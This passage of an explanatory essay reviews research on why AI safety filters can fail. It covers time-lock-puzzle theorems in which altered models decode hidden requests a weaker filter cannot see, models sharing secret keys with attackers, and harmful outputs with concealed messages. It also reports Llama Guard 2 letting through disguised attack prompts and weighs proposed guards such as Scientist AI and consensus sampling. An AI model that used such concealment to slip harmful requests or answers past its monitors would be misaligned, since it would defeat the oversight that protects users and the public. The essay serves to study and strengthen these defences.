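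The model has time to uncover a hidden request, but the filter doesn't. In the earlier picture of a guard's scores as two bell curves, the curves for these harmful prompts and the harmless ones almost coincide. A filter that passes 99% of the harmless prompts therefore passes about 99% of these harmful ones too. More training examples don't help, because the filter still wouldn't have time to uncover the request.

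*Lecture 18* (Marinov and Fitzgerald, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture Gluch gave at MIT, states how much faster the filter has to be. If the model can take t sequential steps, the theorem covers filters that take far fewer than t^ε, where ε is some constant between 0 and 1. With a trillion steps and ε = 0.5, t^ε is a million. A guard that takes a tenth as many steps as its target isn't clearly covered. Because only sequential steps count, a small guard that reasons at length before giving its verdict could take more of them than a large model that answers immediately.

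In two variants of the theorem, the attacker can defeat even filters that run longer than the model, as long as the filters run in polynomial time. Both variants assume that the model cooperates with the attacker. Either the model and the attacker share a secret key, or the model has a public key that anyone can use to send it secret messages.

### Harm that the text doesn't reveal

An output filter has more information than a prompt filter because it reads the answer as well as the prompt. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that an output filter is easy to build when harm is easy to recognise in an answer, so their theorem about output filters concerns harm that is hard to recognise. One example is a complex business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain kinds of client to cut costs.

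They represent harm, meaning what happens when someone acts on an answer, by a measure that neither the model nor the filter has access to and that may take far more computation than either has. They prove that for any harmless model, there is another model and a measure of harm such that the second model's answers are harmful by that measure, yet no polynomial-time filter can tell them from the harmless model's answers. The proof again relies on time-lock puzzles. A filter that ran a thousand times as long as the model would still fail, because it would need to match the computation behind the measure of harm rather than the model's.

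Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, object that the adversary in this proof chooses the measure of harm as well as the model. An innocent prompt can get an answer that reads like a safe one but counts as harmful because it contains a hidden message. In their framework, the standard for a good answer is fixed, and the altered model fails to meet it even when nobody is attacking, as a system is required to do.

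This is a good objection for familiar kinds of harm. An attacker can't redefine what makes a recipe for a nerve agent work, and a filter can learn to recognise such a recipe. But some real harms resemble those in the proof. A long program may contain a deliberate security flaw that no reviewer can find, and a picture may carry a secret message that only its recipient can extract.

Filters that edit prompts face a similar limit. Ball and colleagues connect them to watermarks, hidden signals that let a company verify that its model wrote a text. They prove that if a watermark survives a certain kind of edit, then for some models a fast filter that makes only those edits can't stop the hidden requests either. Nobody has a watermark that survives every edit, so the theorem may not apply to a filter that rewrites prompts heavily. Such a filter may also lose details of what the user wanted.

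### Intelligence and judgment

Ball and colleagues conclude that an AI system's intelligence can't be separated from its judgment. In their view, developers can't make a powerful model safe by leaving it unchanged and using a weaker external model to judge what is harmful.

If developers make the filter as capable as the model, they have to align it too, which may be just as hard as aligning the model. If they succeed, they have a trustworthy model with similar abilities and running costs, and it's unclear why anyone would still use the untrusted one.

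The worry about aligning the filter is serious, but the claim that the filter would make the other model unnecessary is less convincing, because it assumes that a model good enough to judge the work could also do it. Villa and colleagues divide the job between a model that proposes answers and a filter that only accepts or rejects them, and they prove that if each is secure for its own task, the pair is secure for both. The proof doesn't settle the dispute, because it assumes a secure filter, and they accept that the filter may have to be about as complex as the model. But developers might find it easier to train one model to judge and another to create than to train a single model to do both safely.

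*Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of the same work, leaves out most of this philosophical argument and concludes instead that developers must devote at least as many resources to safety as to capability. That conclusion is stronger than the theorems support. The prompt theorem doesn't show that any particular deployed model needs an equally powerful filter, and when harm is hard enough to recognise, even a more powerful filter fails.

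### From some models to deployed ones

The title of Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) also overstates the result. The theorem guarantees that, for every ordinary model, someone could build an altered version that a much faster filter can't protect. This doesn't mean that an honestly trained model already has the weakness, as Marinov and Fitzgerald point out.

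For an outside auditor, however, the existence of such models may be enough. Ball and colleagues argue that an external filter has to work regardless of the model's internals. The altered model almost always behaves exactly like the original on harmless prompts, so an auditor asking ordinary questions would notice nothing. A company that trained the model has more reason to believe that nobody built in such a mode.

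Ball and colleagues also reply that weaknesses that look contrived have often foreshadowed real ones. In 2016, an attacker stole over $60 million through a flaw in smart contracts, programs that handle money on the Ethereum blockchain. Researchers had regarded the flaw as a theoretical curiosity. This is a good reason to take the theorem seriously, but those contracts contained the flaw, and nobody has shown that a deployed model contains the weakness used in the proof.

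The closest evidence comes from small experiments in the conference version. Llama Guard 2 let through 34% of attack prompts, but 66% to 88% when they were disguised in ways that took extra work to read. So a gap in computing power matters in practice. But these disguises were simple and had no cryptographic protection, so a slightly stronger filter could probably learn to read them.

The theorem also concerns guarantees, not average rates. Suppose a guard stops 95% of ordinary attacks and none of the undetectable ones. If one attack in 1,000 is undetectable, the guard still stops 94.9% of all attacks. The difference hardly matters for most kinds of misuse, but with a biological weapon one success could be a catastrophe, and the people most likely to attempt it may also be the most willing to put in the effort to make their attack undetectable.

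A system that filters both prompts and outputs can still block an attack that the prompt filter misses. If a hidden request leads to a plainly written recipe for a weapon, the output filter can detect the recipe without decoding the prompt. The attack then succeeds only if the model also disguises its answer.

The theorem does not cover filters that read the model's internal activity. The model has to uncover a hidden request before it can act on it, so the request may be visible in that activity even though it was invisible in the prompt. Activation probes rely on this kind of access, but they are imperfect, and someone who builds a malicious model could try to disguise its internal activity. Ball and colleagues recommend that government auditors have access to models' weights.

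### A guard without goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a guard that would be as capable as the model it screens but less dangerous. According to the paper, a dangerous agent needs intelligence, ways of acting on the world, and goals. The proposed system, Scientist AI, would have the intelligence, but very limited ways of acting and no goals. One part would form theories to explain what it observes, and another would use those theories to estimate the probability that a statement is true. If someone wrote that a bridge is safe, the system would treat the fact that they wrote it as something to explain, and whether the bridge is safe as a separate question.

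Scientist AI, used as a guard, would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action causes harm and block the action if that probability is above a threshold. Bengio and colleagues require the guard to be at least as capable as the AI it guards. They therefore agree with Ball and colleagues that judging a powerful model takes comparable intelligence, but they want to separate intelligence from goals. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues likewise argue that a system can understand the world without preferring one future to another.

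Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would use the untrusted agent if an equally capable Scientist AI were available. One answer is that Scientist AI would only estimate probabilities, but people want agents to carry out tasks. Bengio and colleagues also think companies may build agents despite the risks, and then someone will have to guard against them.

Another objection, from Ball and colleagues, is that if Scientist AI is trustworthy by design, it's unclear why a second one needs to check it. But an honest system can still give a dangerous answer. Bengio and colleagues want the second check partly because a user might ask Scientist AI to help design a biological weapon.

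The output theorem is a harder problem for the proposal, since even a guard more powerful than its target can miss some harms. Ball and colleagues add that carrying out an action is sometimes the only way to find out whether it is harmful, so a guard may need agency after all. Testing an action this way doesn't help when the harm is irreversible. A guard that reports its uncertainty can instead block what it can't judge.

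Suppose one in 1,000 plans of some kind is harmful and no feasible test can tell which. A well-calibrated guard should give each plan a 0.1% probability of harm. With a threshold of 1%, it passes them all. With a threshold of 0.01%, it blocks them all, including 999 harmless plans for each harmful one. By the earlier rule for guards, blocking is worthwhile if a miss does more than 999 times as much harm as a false refusal. The theorem therefore still allows a guard to stop the harmful plans, but only if it blocks the harmless ones too.

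Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, has since worked on how to align the guard itself. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) argues that, under stated assumptions, training is extremely unlikely to give the predictor hidden goals. The main reason is that training never rewards the predictor for the consequences of its answers, so it has no incentive to manipulate anyone. According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger agents built on top of the predictor. Missing a well-hidden request would be an honest mistake, so a guard could meet all of LawZero's conditions and still fail in the way Ball and colleagues describe.

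### Comparing models instead of judging text

A system can also reduce hidden harm without having any part that recognises it. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, use several models and assume that some number s of them are safe, without knowing which. A randomly chosen model writes an answer, and every model then reports how likely it would have been to write the same one. The system accepts the answer with this probability:

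(average of the s lowest probabilities) / (average of all the probabilities)

Suppose there are three models and s is 2. If each model gives an ordinary answer a probability of 1%, the ratio is 1 and the system always accepts it. If a malicious model gives an answer with a hidden message a probability of 30%, while the other two give it 0.1%, the system accepts it only about 1% of the time. This holds even if the text looks innocent, because the system rejects the answer based on the difference between the models' probabilities.

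If the system rejects R answers in a row, it gives no answer. Kalai and colleagues prove that the system's chance of a harmful output is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models. If that average is one in a million and R is 100, the system's chance is at most one in 10,000.

The method needs safe models that often give similar probabilities to the same answers, and even good models may rarely do so. If each attempt has a 1% chance of acceptance, the system still has no answer after 100 attempts about 37% of the time. The method also offers little protection against attacks that work on many models at once, because the models may then agree on the harmful answer.
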